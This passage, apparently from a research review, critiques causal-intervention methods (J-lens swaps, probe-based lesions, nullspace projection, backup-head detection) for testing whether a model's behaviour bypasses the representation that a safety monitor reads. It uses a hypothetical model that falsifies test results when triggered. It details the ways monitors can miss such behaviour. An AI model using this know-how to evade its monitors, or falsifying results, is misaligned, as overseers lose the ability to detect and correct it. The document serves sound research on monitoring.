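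In the two-hop test, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. This weakens the two-hop result, because we would expect the same pattern if the intermediate's vector worked by containing part of the answer. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. Qwen may represent France and Paris as variations on a general "Frenchness", and so could find the capital without first working out the country. Nanda thinks this is unlikely for Claude, because swapping the intermediate worked better than swapping the answer in Claude's middle layers.

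The two-hop swaps worked well in Gemma-3-4B-it. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 92 percent. After Zahedi and colleagues swapped "Texas" for "California" at the "Dallas" token, the model gave "Sacramento" 89 percent. Over a larger set of such questions, swaps at the city's token could redirect the answer 92 to 98 percent of the time. A forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports a failure on a much older and smaller model, which may have less of this structure.

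The evidence that answers depend on an unspoken intermediate concept is therefore good for Claude and Gemma and mixed for Qwen. Nanda's review does not report a test of the two dissociations that matter most for determining whether behaviour bypasses the representations a monitor reads.

### Two dissociations

In the first experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They gave the model four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depends on the language, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway through. They then swapped the concept of the true language for that of another language across the tokens of the question.

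When the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the concept of Spanish with French, the model said that the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the country's currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still noticed the switch when the researchers inserted a French sentence. Across all eight passages, naming the language and answering questions that depended on it followed the swap on essentially every trial, while continuing the passage and noticing an inserted sentence in another language hardly changed.

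The second experiment used eleven passages with line breaks at a regular width. To continue such a passage, a model has to track roughly how many characters are on the current line. At every token, the researchers replaced each count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties. In one passage, the line length the model reported changed from 46 to 65. When it was asked only for the first letter of the count, its answer changed from "F" to "S". But when it continued the passage, it still broke the line in the same place.

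The first-letter answer, "S", fits a count in the sixties but would also fit one in the seventies, so it is less specific than the reported number. The reported number was off by one, since an exact mapping would turn 46 into 66. Even so, across the eleven passages, the answers to both questions reliably followed the swap, while the line breaks did not.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that many automatic computations "do not causally route through the J-space". The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of a global workspace in the brain, interpret the language result the same way. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they write that "only high-level non-routine behavior is affected, while routine tasks remain unchanged". Both experiments show that some tasks depend on the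 edited coordinates much more than others, but it is harder to establish whether the unaffected tasks bypass the J-space.

### What the unaffected tasks show

The language swap covered only the question tokens. The passage's tokens still carried their original information about Spanish, including whatever was in their J-space. Because a transformer can use the activations at all earlier tokens when it processes later ones, the model could have used that information to continue the passage. Every Spanish word it wrote would also have given it further evidence of the language.

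The result therefore shows that continuation does not need the language recorded at the question tokens, but it could still pass through the J-space at the passage tokens. A stricter test would swap the language at every token, including those the model writes. If the model still wrote Spanish, it could not be relying on an unedited copy of the language coordinates elsewhere in the text.

Another problem with the language-switch question is that the passage contained both Spanish and French, so both may have been active at the question tokens. Swapping them would then leave both active, and "Yes" would still be the natural answer. If they were equally active, the swap would change nothing. This would undercut the researchers' argument that the swap made the surrounding language match the inserted French sentence, so a model relying on the J-space should have missed the intrusion. Replacing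 Spanish with French, without also replacing French with Spanish, would be a better test.

The count swap covered every token, so it avoids the first problem. But when the model was only continuing the passage, number words did not appear in the J-lens readouts. The coordinates for counts in the forties and sixties were presumably close to zero, so exchanging them would have barely changed the activation. The line break would then have stayed in the same place however the model was keeping count.

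The two question tasks do not solve this problem, because they brought the count into the J-space. They show that the swap works when the J-space contains a count to exchange, but they cannot show that the swap changed anything during ordinary continuation.

The J-lens shows no count, which is better evidence for a bypass because it suggests that the model stored the count in another format. Researchers could test this by finding the stored count with another method, changing it, and checking whether the line break moves. If it did, a monitor that looked only for number words would miss the count the model uses. The result would not show whether the model keeps the count outside its working memory or in a part of it that the J-lens cannot read.

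Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, in the same collection of commentaries, make this distinction explicit by using "W-space" for whatever working memory the model really has and treating the J-space as an approximation to it. The W-space might have a single representation of dogs, while the J-lens has separate vectors for "Dog", "DOG" and the French word "chien". The W-space might also have a representation of sheepdogs, which may not correspond to any single token. A swap could therefore fail because it edits only a few of the vectors for a concept, or because the concept has no J-lens vector.

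### Why a swap can fail on a route the model uses

A swap can fail if the researcher chooses an unsuitable direction, layer, token or strength. The Gemma experiments show how misleading such a failure can be.

Zahedi and colleagues gave the model five examples of a task and then a new item, such as a country whose capital it had to name. They tried to change the answer by editing the activation at that item's token, one layer at a time. The J-lens swap removed the activation's component along the old word and added twice that amount along the new one. For comparison, they copied in the entire activation from a prompt that contained the new word.

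| Task | J-lens swap, at its best layer | Random edit of the same size | Copying the whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 0% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 1% | 95% |
| Word to antonym | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 1% | 0% | 88% |

Finding antonyms and translating words both use the activation at the word's token, since the answer usually followed that activation when the team copied it. If the team had run only the J-lens swaps, they might have concluded that these tasks bypass the activation, because the J-lens directions did not match the way the model represented the words. Early in the model, the lens ranked a country first or second at its own token, but ranked the words in these tasks only about 200th.

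The averaging step may be the cause. The J-lens ranked words with many meanings worse than words with few, and Zahedi and colleagues suggest that averaging over contexts keeps only a word's consistent effects. A country's name has much the same effect in every context, but a word like "flat", which has 24 dictionary senses, does not. The researchers recommend checking that the J-lens shows a word at its own token before using that word's direction for a swap.

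Even for countries, the swap worked only in some layers. Replacing the activation at "Russia" with one from a prompt about Japan changed the model's answer from Moscow to Tokyo up to layer 21, but had no effect from layer 22 onwards. By then, later tokens already carried the information, so an edit at layer 25 alone would have wrongly suggested that the answer bypassed the country representation.

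The choice of token mattered just as much. In the two-hop questions, the name of the state was readable both at the city's token and at the final token, where the model gives its answer. Editing it at the city's token redirected the answer, but the model did not use the copy at the final token. Someone who tested only the final token could wrongly conclude that the model bypassed the state. The language experiment carries a similar risk because it did not edit the passage tokens.

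The J-lens's restriction to single tokens can also make a swap fail. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the opening fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven", did not change the answer. They then made vectors for the whole names by averaging activations from passages that ended just before the name would appear. Swapping those changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". The model had been using the composer's identity even though the first swap had no effect.

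A stronger edit may not solve these problems. Nanda points out that a J-lens vector is a noisy estimate of the model's own direction for a concept. An edit along that vector may change only part of the concept, and strengthening the edit also adds more of the error. Nanda therefore expects noise in the lens to matter more for interventions than for reading.

A failed swap is much more informative if an edit outside the J-space does change the behaviour. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a case in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, using an arithmetic task in which the model may adopt a value it has been shown. The study divided the activation into its J-space component and the remainder, then swapped each between runs in which the model adopted the value and runs in which it did not. Swapping the J-space component left the rate of adoption at 45 to 47 percent.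 Swapping the remainder reduced it to zero, as did swapping the whole activation. The result held whether the decomposition used 5 J-lens vectors or 200.

This is better evidence of a bypass than either null result from Claude, because it shows that information outside the J-space changes the behaviour. The information could still return to the J-space at a later layer, and only clamping the J-space, as Gurnee and colleagues did for unspoken concepts, could rule that out.

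## Checking that a lesion removed its target and left no backup

A lesion that leaves a behaviour unchanged is as hard to interpret as a failed swap. Take the model from the worked example, which falsifies test results in 60 percent of runs with the trigger. Suppose a researcher removes the monitored direction, M, at layer 20, and the model still falsifies results in 58 percent of runs. There are at least four possible explanations:

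- The target survived. Other directions at layer 20 carried the same information, and the behaviour used those.
- The model rebuilt the target. A later layer worked it out again from the rest of the activation and wrote it back into M.
- A backup route took over. The behaviour normally runs through M, but another path carried it once M was gone.
- The behaviour never used the information in M.

An overseer would respond differently to each case. If a copy survived, the behaviour can bypass the monitored direction, but a monitor that also read the copy would cover it. If the model rebuilt the target, there may be no bypass, because the behaviour still passed through M at a later layer. If a backup route took over, the monitor reads a cause of the behaviour in ordinary runs, but the model can also produce the behaviour without that cause. The monitor reads a by-product only if the behaviour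 never used the information.

### Fitting a new probe after the lesion

A common way to lesion a concept is to train a probe for it and then remove the probe's direction. To test whether this removes the concept, Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small four-layer models on tasks that require tracking a known quantity. In the parity task, the model receives a string of 0s and 1s and has to output after each digit whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In the bracket task, it has to output how deeply nested the current bracket is. Some models were transformers, and others used recurrent designs such as Mamba, which carries a running state from token to token.

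Jiang trained a probe to read the quantity at one layer, removed the probe's direction, and trained a new probe on the altered activations at the same layer. The new probe was as accurate as the old one, whereas it would have done no better than chance if the lesion had removed the quantity. For a transformer on the bracket task, both probes were 100 percent accurate. For a Mamba model on parity, accuracy was 98.7 percent before the lesion and 98.8 percent after it. Across 60 trained models, 58 of the new probes scored within 0.02 of the original. A probe for more than two classes uses several directions, and the quantity could still be read after all of them were removed at once.

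For example, suppose a model stores a quantity y twice, so that its activation is h = (y, y). If a probe reads only the first number, removing what it reads gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. The model's performance collapses if the later layers use the first number and stays the same if they use the second. Neither outcome shows whether the model needs y, because y was available throughout.

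A large drop in performance is therefore just as ambiguous as no drop. On the bracket task, removing the probe's direction lowered the transformer's accuracy by close to a third, even though the new probe could still read the depth perfectly.

If M is defined as the direction a deployed monitor's probe reads, the lesion did remove M, and behaviour that survives can run without that direction at that layer. This doesn't show that the behaviour can run without the concept, because the model may hold another copy of it. A refitted probe distinguishes the two claims and may also find the copy that the monitor should have been reading.

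### Removing every linear copy

Jiang's replacement for the single-direction lesion is iterative nullspace projection, a method from earlier work on erasing concepts:

1. Train a probe and record its direction.
2. Remove that direction from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, record its direction and remove that too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance, or until the number of directions reaches a set limit.

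A probe's nullspace is the set of vectors that have no component along its direction, so each round projects the activations into the nullspace of the latest probe. If Q is a matrix whose columns span the k recorded directions, with each column of length one and at right angles to the others, the complete lesion is

h′ = h − QQᵀh

This is the single-direction formula applied to k directions at once. Jiang then ran the model with this lesion in place and measured the loss as a share of what the model had to lose:

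loss = (normal accuracy − lesioned accuracy) / (normal accuracy − chance accuracy)

A loss of 1 means that the model fell to chance. For comparison, Jiang removed random subspaces of the same size.

On parity and a second task, tracking the combined effect of a series of shuffles, removing one direction had lowered the models' performance by 0 to 4.9 percent, which would suggest that they hardly used the representation. The new lesion, which removed the whole subspace, reversed that conclusion. It lowered performance by 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces lowered it by at most 0.039.

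These results are best understood as a test of the method on a case where the model almost certainly depended on the probed quantity, since that quantity was the answer it had to give and the lesion was usually at the last layer. The single-direction lesion failed to reveal this dependence. The size of the contrast is less certain, because Jiang reports larger single-direction drops on parity in a separate control analysis, of 19 percent for Mamba and 32 percent for the transformer.

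Removing many directions can seriously damage a model even when the directions are chosen at random. On the bracket task, every model reached the limit of 100 directions, in layers with only 128 dimensions, and removing 100 random directions caused average losses between 0.31 and 0.64. Jiang therefore compared the lesions at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 0.83 from removing the probe's subspace and 0.04 from removing a random one.

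Concepts are harder to erase from larger models. Jiang fine-tuned two small pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on parity and removed up to 256 of their 768 dimensions. The models lost 0.71 and 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 when Jiang removed random subspaces. But across both tasks, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before the 256-dimension limit. On parity, a new probe still averaged 54 percent for Pythia and 64 percent for Mamba, where chance is 50. Jiang treats these losses as lower bounds on the losses from complete erasure. Frontier models have far wider residual streams, so completely erasing a concept from one may require removing far more directions.

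### What a linear probe cannot rule out

Iterative nullspace projection stops when linear probes fail, but a model can store information in a form that no linear probe detects. Suppose two numbers in the activation, a and b, are each +1 or −1 at random, and the concept is their product. Neither number predicts the product, and no weighted sum of them does either. A later layer could still compute the product, because transformer layers are nonlinear.

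Jiang checked how much a nonlinear probe could add to the linear probes on the undamaged activations. It improved accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points at the layers that mattered most, although it added about 6 at one early layer. The linear probes were therefore missing little before the lesion, but nonlinear information could still have remained after it. Fitting a nonlinear probe to the lesioned activations would be a more direct check. If that probe succeeded, it would show that the concept survived, but a failure would be inconclusive because another kind of probe might still succeed. No current method guarantees complete removal, and Jiang cites earlier work in which a concept erased from one kind of nonlinear probe could still be detected by another.

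In one of Jiang's parity runs, removing 23 directions from a Mamba model's activation brought a new probe down to 51.4 percent accuracy, yet the model solved the task as well as before. Because the lesion was at the last layer, the output must still have come from the lesioned activation, so the result does not show a complete bypass, though it looks like one. Either the model was using a form of the answer that a linear probe misses, or something went wrong in the measurement.

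Lesions can also miss their target because of simple mistakes. Mamba's code returns a layer's output separately from the running total it will be added to, so a researcher can accidentally probe one vector and lesion the other. Jiang also found that the pretrained Mamba model's activations varied no more along the probe's parity direction than along a random direction. Removing the parity direction changed accuracy by 0.02 percent, but with so little variation to remove, this result gives no evidence about whether the model used parity.

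### Checking that the target did not return

Later layers can recompute a concept even after a complete lesion at one layer, as they can after a clamp at a single layer. The simplest check is to read M at later layers after the lesion. A stronger check is to hold M fixed at every later layer and see whether the behaviour changes.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a clamp of this kind removed most of the effect of swapping the part of a concept's vector that lies outside the J-space. For the 90 two-hop prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built the vector for each unspoken concept, such as "spider", without using the J-lens. They averaged the activations over other prompts that implied the concept and subtracted the average over all concepts. The J-space part of this vector was the combination of 25 J-lens vectors that best matched it. This part typically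 accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it worked far better than swapping the remainder.

| What the researchers swapped | Two-hop answer changed to fit | Named item changed to fit |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 6% | 0% |

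The right-hand column comes from the task in which the model silently chose an item, such as a sport, and then named it. A swap counted as a success if the new item reached the model's top five answers, which is a looser standard than in the two-hop task, where the answer had to come first. In the item-choosing task, the J-space part held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. The researchers scaled all the swaps to the same size, so swap size does not explain why swapping the remainder failed.

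The result was similar when researchers injected a "thought" into the model and it had to report it. Injecting the J-space part worked nearly as well as injecting the J-lens vector. The remainder produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength, and almost none under the clamp.

The 6 percent should be read with care because the clamp held the original concept's coordinates at their normal values. The J-space still contained "spider" at full strength while the remainder pointed to another animal, so the test shows that the remainder rarely overrides a conflicting signal in the J-space. An overseer worries more about a J-space that contains no relevant signal. A researcher could test that case by removing both concepts from the J-space at every layer and then swapping the remainder.

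The same researchers also lesioned the J-space as a whole. At each token, and at every layer in a band, they removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. Repeating the lesion across layers makes it harder for a concept to return. They then ran a positive control, testing the lesion on a behaviour that should depend on its target. The heaviest version of the lesion reduced accuracy to near zero on two-hop questions that the model normally answered almost perfectly.

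A lesion that passes such a control is strong enough to abolish one behaviour that depends on the J-space, which makes another behaviour's survival more informative. The lesion can still leave a concept that was only the eleventh strongest, so a researcher interested in a particular concept should also fit a new probe for that concept.

### Redundant routes

Suppose that a model can produce a behaviour through either of two routes and that each is sufficient. Removing the routes separately and together gives these rates:

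| | Route B intact | Route B removed |
|---|---|---|
| Route A intact | 100% | 100% |
| Route A removed | 100% | 0% |

A researcher who removes one route at a time sees no effect either time and wrongly concludes that neither matters. Lesioning both routes together has an effect of 100 points, while the effects of the single lesions add up to 0. The 100-point difference is the interaction between the routes.

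Suppose either of two routes can produce a behaviour, and route A runs through M while route B does not. If the behaviour survives a lesion of M, a researcher may wrongly conclude that M is not a cause of it. If it survives a lesion of B, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the suspected bypass does not exist. The second mistake is worse for an overseer, who would then dismiss a route that could produce the behaviour while M is inactive.

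Language models do compensate for lesions in this way. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda measured this effect for individual heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They ran the open model Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data and replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's output on other text. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model made up for part of the loss, but rarely for all of it.

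Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much damage such compensation can hide. They used a well-studied task in which GPT-2 small reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the correct name to the output. The correct name normally scores 2.57 higher than the other name, and removing all three heads reduced this margin only to 2.29.

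Eight other heads had compensated. Their direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the main heads were removed. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The team also removed the main heads while freezing the eight backups at their outputs from the undamaged model. This kept the backups' normal contribution but stopped them from compensating. Freezing them lowered the margin by another 0.57, so the increase in their output had been supporting the answer.

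It is difficult to find such backups in advance. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on any measure that examines one component at a time in the undamaged model. Their own method measures each component twice:

score = effect of removing it after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

This score identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. It was less reliable across twelve tests covering four kinds of attention head, where it agreed with the measured amount of repair in eleven but had an average rank correlation of only 0.12. Such a search can therefore turn up candidate backup routes, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. To apply the search to a monitor, a researcher would lesion M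 first and then remove other components one by one.

### Whether backups switch on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose an explanation for apparent backup in which some components oppose the main signal all the time and stop when a lesion removes it, rather than staying idle until they are needed. For example, suppose a main component adds 5 to the margin, other components add 6, and an opposing component that responds to the main one subtracts 2, for a total of 9. Removing the main component also removes the opposition, so the margin falls to 6, a drop of only 3 even though the main component was adding 5.

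Ahmad and colleagues weakened the main signal gradually to tell the two explanations apart. A component that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, while a counterweight should respond in proportion from the start. They asked four open models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly, 52 of them as counterweights and 16 in the same direction as the main signal. In GPT-2's name-copying task, seven of the ten heads they could test showed the same roughly linear response, all as counterweights.

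This is good evidence against a switch in the components they tested. But it covers only the true-or-false answer to one type of question and one older circuit, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that other components may switch on only after a lesion. In a monitoring test, a single lesion would understate how much the behaviour normally depends on M under either explanation. A counterweight is already active in ordinary runs, so a researcher can detect it by varying M within its normal range, whereas a dormant backup may be undetectable until M is removed.

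### Damage from unnatural activations

A lesion can also break a behaviour that never used its target, by giving later layers activations unlike those in training. Normalisation can cause this because the model rescales the residual stream vector before each layer reads it, so a large change to M also changes the scale of every other direction. Gong and colleagues controlled for this by rerunning their lesions with the rescaling factors from the undamaged run, which made the known backups easier to distinguish, with an AUC of 0.983.

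Values that are each normal can also form an abnormal combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations have two coordinates and fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the activation (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that replacing coordinates in this way can produce unnatural activations for almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

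Grant and colleagues also found such shifts in practice, with three common intervention methods. A shift is harmless if it has no effect on later layers. For an activation h, a shift v and the next weight matrix W, this happens when Wv = 0, because W(h + v) then equals Wh. A harmful shift can activate a pathway that natural inputs never use. The behaviour may then fail for reasons unrelated to M, or persist through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs.

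The risk depends on what the researcher puts in place of the original value. Ahmad and colleagues compare the options on a single scale, on which +1 is the value the model had, −1 is the value it would have for the matching prompt of the opposite class, and 0 is halfway between. If the two prompts give a neuron the values a and a′, with midpoint m, then setting the neuron to v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

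Suppose a neuron has the value 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart, so their midpoint is m = 4. Setting the neuron to zero in the true statement gives λ = 2(4 − 0) / (2 − 6) = −2. This gives the model a "false" signal twice as strong as a real false statement would, instead of removing the signal.

Setting the neuron to its average over many prompts works better if the average is 4, since the dose is then 0. But if another pair of statements gives the values 7 and 6, the same replacement has a dose of −5, because the two values are close together and both are far from the average. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 with this method.

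| Replacement for M | Dose it gives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Depends on how far the midpoint is from zero | A strong false signal if M is rarely near zero |
| Average over balanced prompts | About 0 across prompts, but sometimes large for a single pair | Extreme values for some prompts |
| Value from a random prompt for the same task | About +1 or −1, depending on the class of that prompt | No change in some runs and a full reversal in others |
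| Value from unrelated text | Similar to zero if M is usually near zero in such text, but noisier | A false signal that varies between runs |
| Value from the matching no-trigger prompt | −1 | An unnatural combination with the rest of the activation |

The last row is the clamp that gives the natural direct effect. It keeps M within its normal range for each pair of prompts, which is another reason to prefer it to zeroing M. Averaging may suit a researcher who has no matched prompts, but they would need to check the dose for each prompt.

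### When restoring the target repairs the behaviour

A researcher who suspects that a lesion caused general damage might restore the original activation and check whether the behaviour recovers. Recovery is weak evidence that M carries the relevant concept, because restoring the original activation undoes every effect of the lesion, including any damage from an unnatural activation.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that removing, probing and restoring attention heads can, even together, wrongly suggest that a head determines which operation a model performs. One experiment tested the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on adding and subtracting clock times. Removing five attention heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 on these questions and by at most 0.486 on other kinds. Probes could read information about the task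 from the heads, and restoring the most important head's activation over the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage.

Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition question into a subtraction question. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying the activation from another subtraction question raised it by 1.338. The head's activation affected the scores of many answers at once and did not specifically carry "add".

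Quirke ran the full set of controls on about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and no tested head transferred an operation cleanly. The heads may still hold the information, because the transfer method can fail even with a vector known to carry a task. Such a vector raised the success rate from 27 to 80 percent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. The results show that a component can be necessary, readable and repairable without evidence that it carries the proposed content.

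### A checklist for lesion tests

1. Confirm that the code reads and lesions the same vector, and that M varies enough across the test prompts for removing it to matter.
2. Choose the replacement value. Use the value from the matching no-trigger prompt where possible, and record how far each replacement lies from M's normal range.
3. Fit a new linear probe to the lesioned activations, followed by a nonlinear one. If either can still read the concept, remove more directions or limit the claim to the direction that the lesion removed.
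4. Read M at later layers and tokens. If the concept has returned, hold M fixed at every layer the monitor reads and repeat the test.
5. Apply the lesion to a behaviour that is known to depend on M. If that behaviour survives, the lesion is too weak for a null result to mean anything.
6. If the target behaviour fails, compare the damage with that from random lesions of the same size, and check whether the lesioned activations resemble natural ones. Then use a swap to test whether M carries the proposed concept.
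7. If the target behaviour survives, keep the lesion in place and remove other components, separately and in groups. Freeze any suspected backups at their normal outputs to see whether they were compensating.
8. Report which of the four explanations the checks have ruled out. Claim that the behaviour never used M only if the target was gone, it did not return, and varying M within its normal range leaves the behaviour unchanged.

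## When one task fails and another survives

If a lesion abolishes one task and spares another, both tasks may still use the lesioned representation, because the surviving task may need less of it. Tim Shallice named this problem the resource artefact in 1988. Davies quotes Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This difference doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for each, because rare words are harder to read.

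*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) compares this to walking and running. Many people who walk normally can hardly run, although both activities use the same legs and lungs. The psychologist Karl Lashley reported a similar pattern in rats in 1930. Destroying more than 15 percent of the cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed their ability to run a complex maze, but they could still run a simpler one after losing as much as 50 percent.

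### Performance-resource curves

A component's resource is the working capacity it has available for a task. For this idea to apply, Davies requires that damage to the component reduces the resource and that performance never improves as the resource shrinks. A performance-resource curve plots performance on a task against the amount of the resource left. Two tasks that use the same component can have different curves.

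Suppose task A needs 30 percent of a component's capacity, task B needs 70 percent, and each fails completely if it has less. Task C does not use the component.

| Capacity left after the lesion | Task A (needs 30%) | Task B (needs 70%) | Task C (needs none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 80% | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 50% | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
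| 20% | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

Suppose tasks A and B use the same component, but B needs more of it. A lesion that leaves 50 percent of the component intact could then abolish B and spare A. At that strength, A looks exactly like task C, which bypasses the component, and only a heavier lesion distinguishes A from C. In real models, performance usually declines gradually as the lesion gets heavier instead of dropping all at once, but a single lesion is just as ambiguous in that case.

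The resource artefact can occur only if some of the monitored representation, M, remains after the lesion. If a lesion removed all of M and nothing restored it, any task that needed M would fail. The artefact is therefore a risk whenever removal is incomplete, as it often is in large models.

### Lesioning the J-space across fourteen tasks

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the broadest test of this kind on a production model. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-space lesion that had brought two-hop accuracy close to zero. This lesion removes the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers. They exempted the ten most likely next tokens in an undisturbed run, so that the lesion would disrupt the model's silent reasoning without stopping it from saying its answer. The light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges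 of layers. For comparison, they also removed random directions over the medium range.

The first test applied the lesion to ordinary text, where at most positions it disturbed the next-token prediction much less than it had in the two-hop questions. The predictions it did change tended to depend on something the passage implied but did not state, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name or the historical setting of a speech. The lesioned model still wrote fluently, but its continuations were more generic.

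The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 fourteen tasks and compared its scores with those of the undamaged model. They also tested an undamaged copy of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Score at or near normal, even under the heavy lesion | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences are acceptable English |
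| Score well below that of undamaged Haiku 4.5 | Multi-hop reasoning, translation, writing sonnets, summarising, trivia questions, completing analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher |
| Much smaller loss when the model wrote out its working | School mathematics problems, which the model answered both directly and with written working |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lesioned model can still parse, classify and extract text, but struggles to infer an abstract description of its context and write something that depends on that description. This is a fair summary of the scores, but it doesn't establish whether the surviving tasks bypass the J-space or use what remains of it after the lesion.

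### The case that the surviving tasks bypass the J-space

The heavy lesion almost eliminated two-hop reasoning but had essentially no effect on five other tasks. If all five relied on the J-space to some degree, we might expect a clear drop in performance on at least one.

The swap experiments provide a different kind of evidence. A swap replaces one concept in the J-space with another at the same strength, without reducing the J-space's capacity, so even a task that needs only a little of the representation should receive the wrong value. In the language and line-wrapping experiments, swaps that redirected the answers to direct questions left text continuation largely unaffected. Those experiments had weaknesses of their own, but a difference in how much of the J-space each task needs would not explain their results.

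When Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping the intermediate results affected its answer, but swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the first addition happens outside the J-space. The evidence is better for 17 than for 4, because their analysis found "seventeen" among the active J-lens vectors, so there was something to swap, but did not find 4.

The model can also use information without the word for it appearing in the J-space. The researchers showed it a passage in the past tense and asked it either to predict the next word or to say when the events took place. When it predicted the next word, it used the right tense, although "past" never appeared in the J-lens readout. When it had to say when the events took place, "past" appeared while it was reading the passage. Likewise, it continued a passage in British spelling with "colour" when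 the J-lens readout showed little or no sign of the dialect. Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English could depend on similar grammatical information outside the J-space.

### The case that they need less of it

The lesion left much of the J-space intact. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at a given position and layer, and the lesion removed at most the ten strongest, not counting the exempted words. The model could still have used the remaining vectors for a task that needs only one or two concepts.

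The exemption for likely next words may also have protected some tasks more than others. A sentiment question has only a few possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative". All of them are probably among the ten most likely next tokens when the model answers, in which case the lesion spared the words the task needs. The same could be true of multiple-choice letters. But "spider" is not a likely next word when the model is about to say how many legs the animal has, so the lesion could remove it.

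There is also direct evidence that some tasks take up more of the J-space than others. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy a sentence while thinking about two other things. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, both often appeared in the J-lens readout at the same token. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2, the two rarely appeared together. Where one was present, the other was present at 9 percent of tokens, compared with 29 percent in a shuffled control. The answer reached the top five J-lens words in 72 percent of trials, compared with 95 percent when the calculation was the only mental task. Calculating therefore seems to interfere with other content in a way that holding a concept in mind does not.

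The lesion harmed mathematics performance much more when the model had to answer directly than when it could write out its working. The researchers suggest that writing down intermediate steps reduces how much the model must hold in the J-space. But the lesion's exemption for likely next words could produce the same result, because each intermediate number becomes a likely next word just before the model writes it. Under either explanation, the model may still use the J-space for each step, so its success with written working does not show that it bypasses the J-space.

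Haiku, a small undamaged model, did better than the lesioned Sonnet on the seven badly affected tasks, so these tasks do not require all of Sonnet's ability. The lesion must have done something more specific than make Sonnet a slightly weaker model. But Haiku also has a J-space, which it uses for two-hop questions. A task that a small model can do may still need a large share of that model's J-space.

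The results on the fourteen tasks are therefore good evidence that multi-hop reasoning and the other badly affected tasks depend on the J-space more than sentiment classification does, but weak evidence that sentiment classification or any other surviving task bypasses it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict in advance which tasks will use the J-space.

### Separating lighter use from bypass

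The most informative remedy is to vary the strength of the lesion, for example by removing 5, 10, 20 and then 40 J-lens vectors at each position, and compare how performance on each task changes across the whole range. A task that uses the J-space lightly should eventually fail, while performance on one that bypasses it should stay level. The three versions of the lesion do not provide this comparison, because they vary the range of layers rather than the number of vectors removed at each layer.

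Removing enough J-lens vectors would erase the entire activation and break every task, so a researcher cannot keep increasing the strength of the removal until the J-space is empty. The researcher should therefore plot a second curve for removing random directions, and rely only on strengths at which random removal does little harm.

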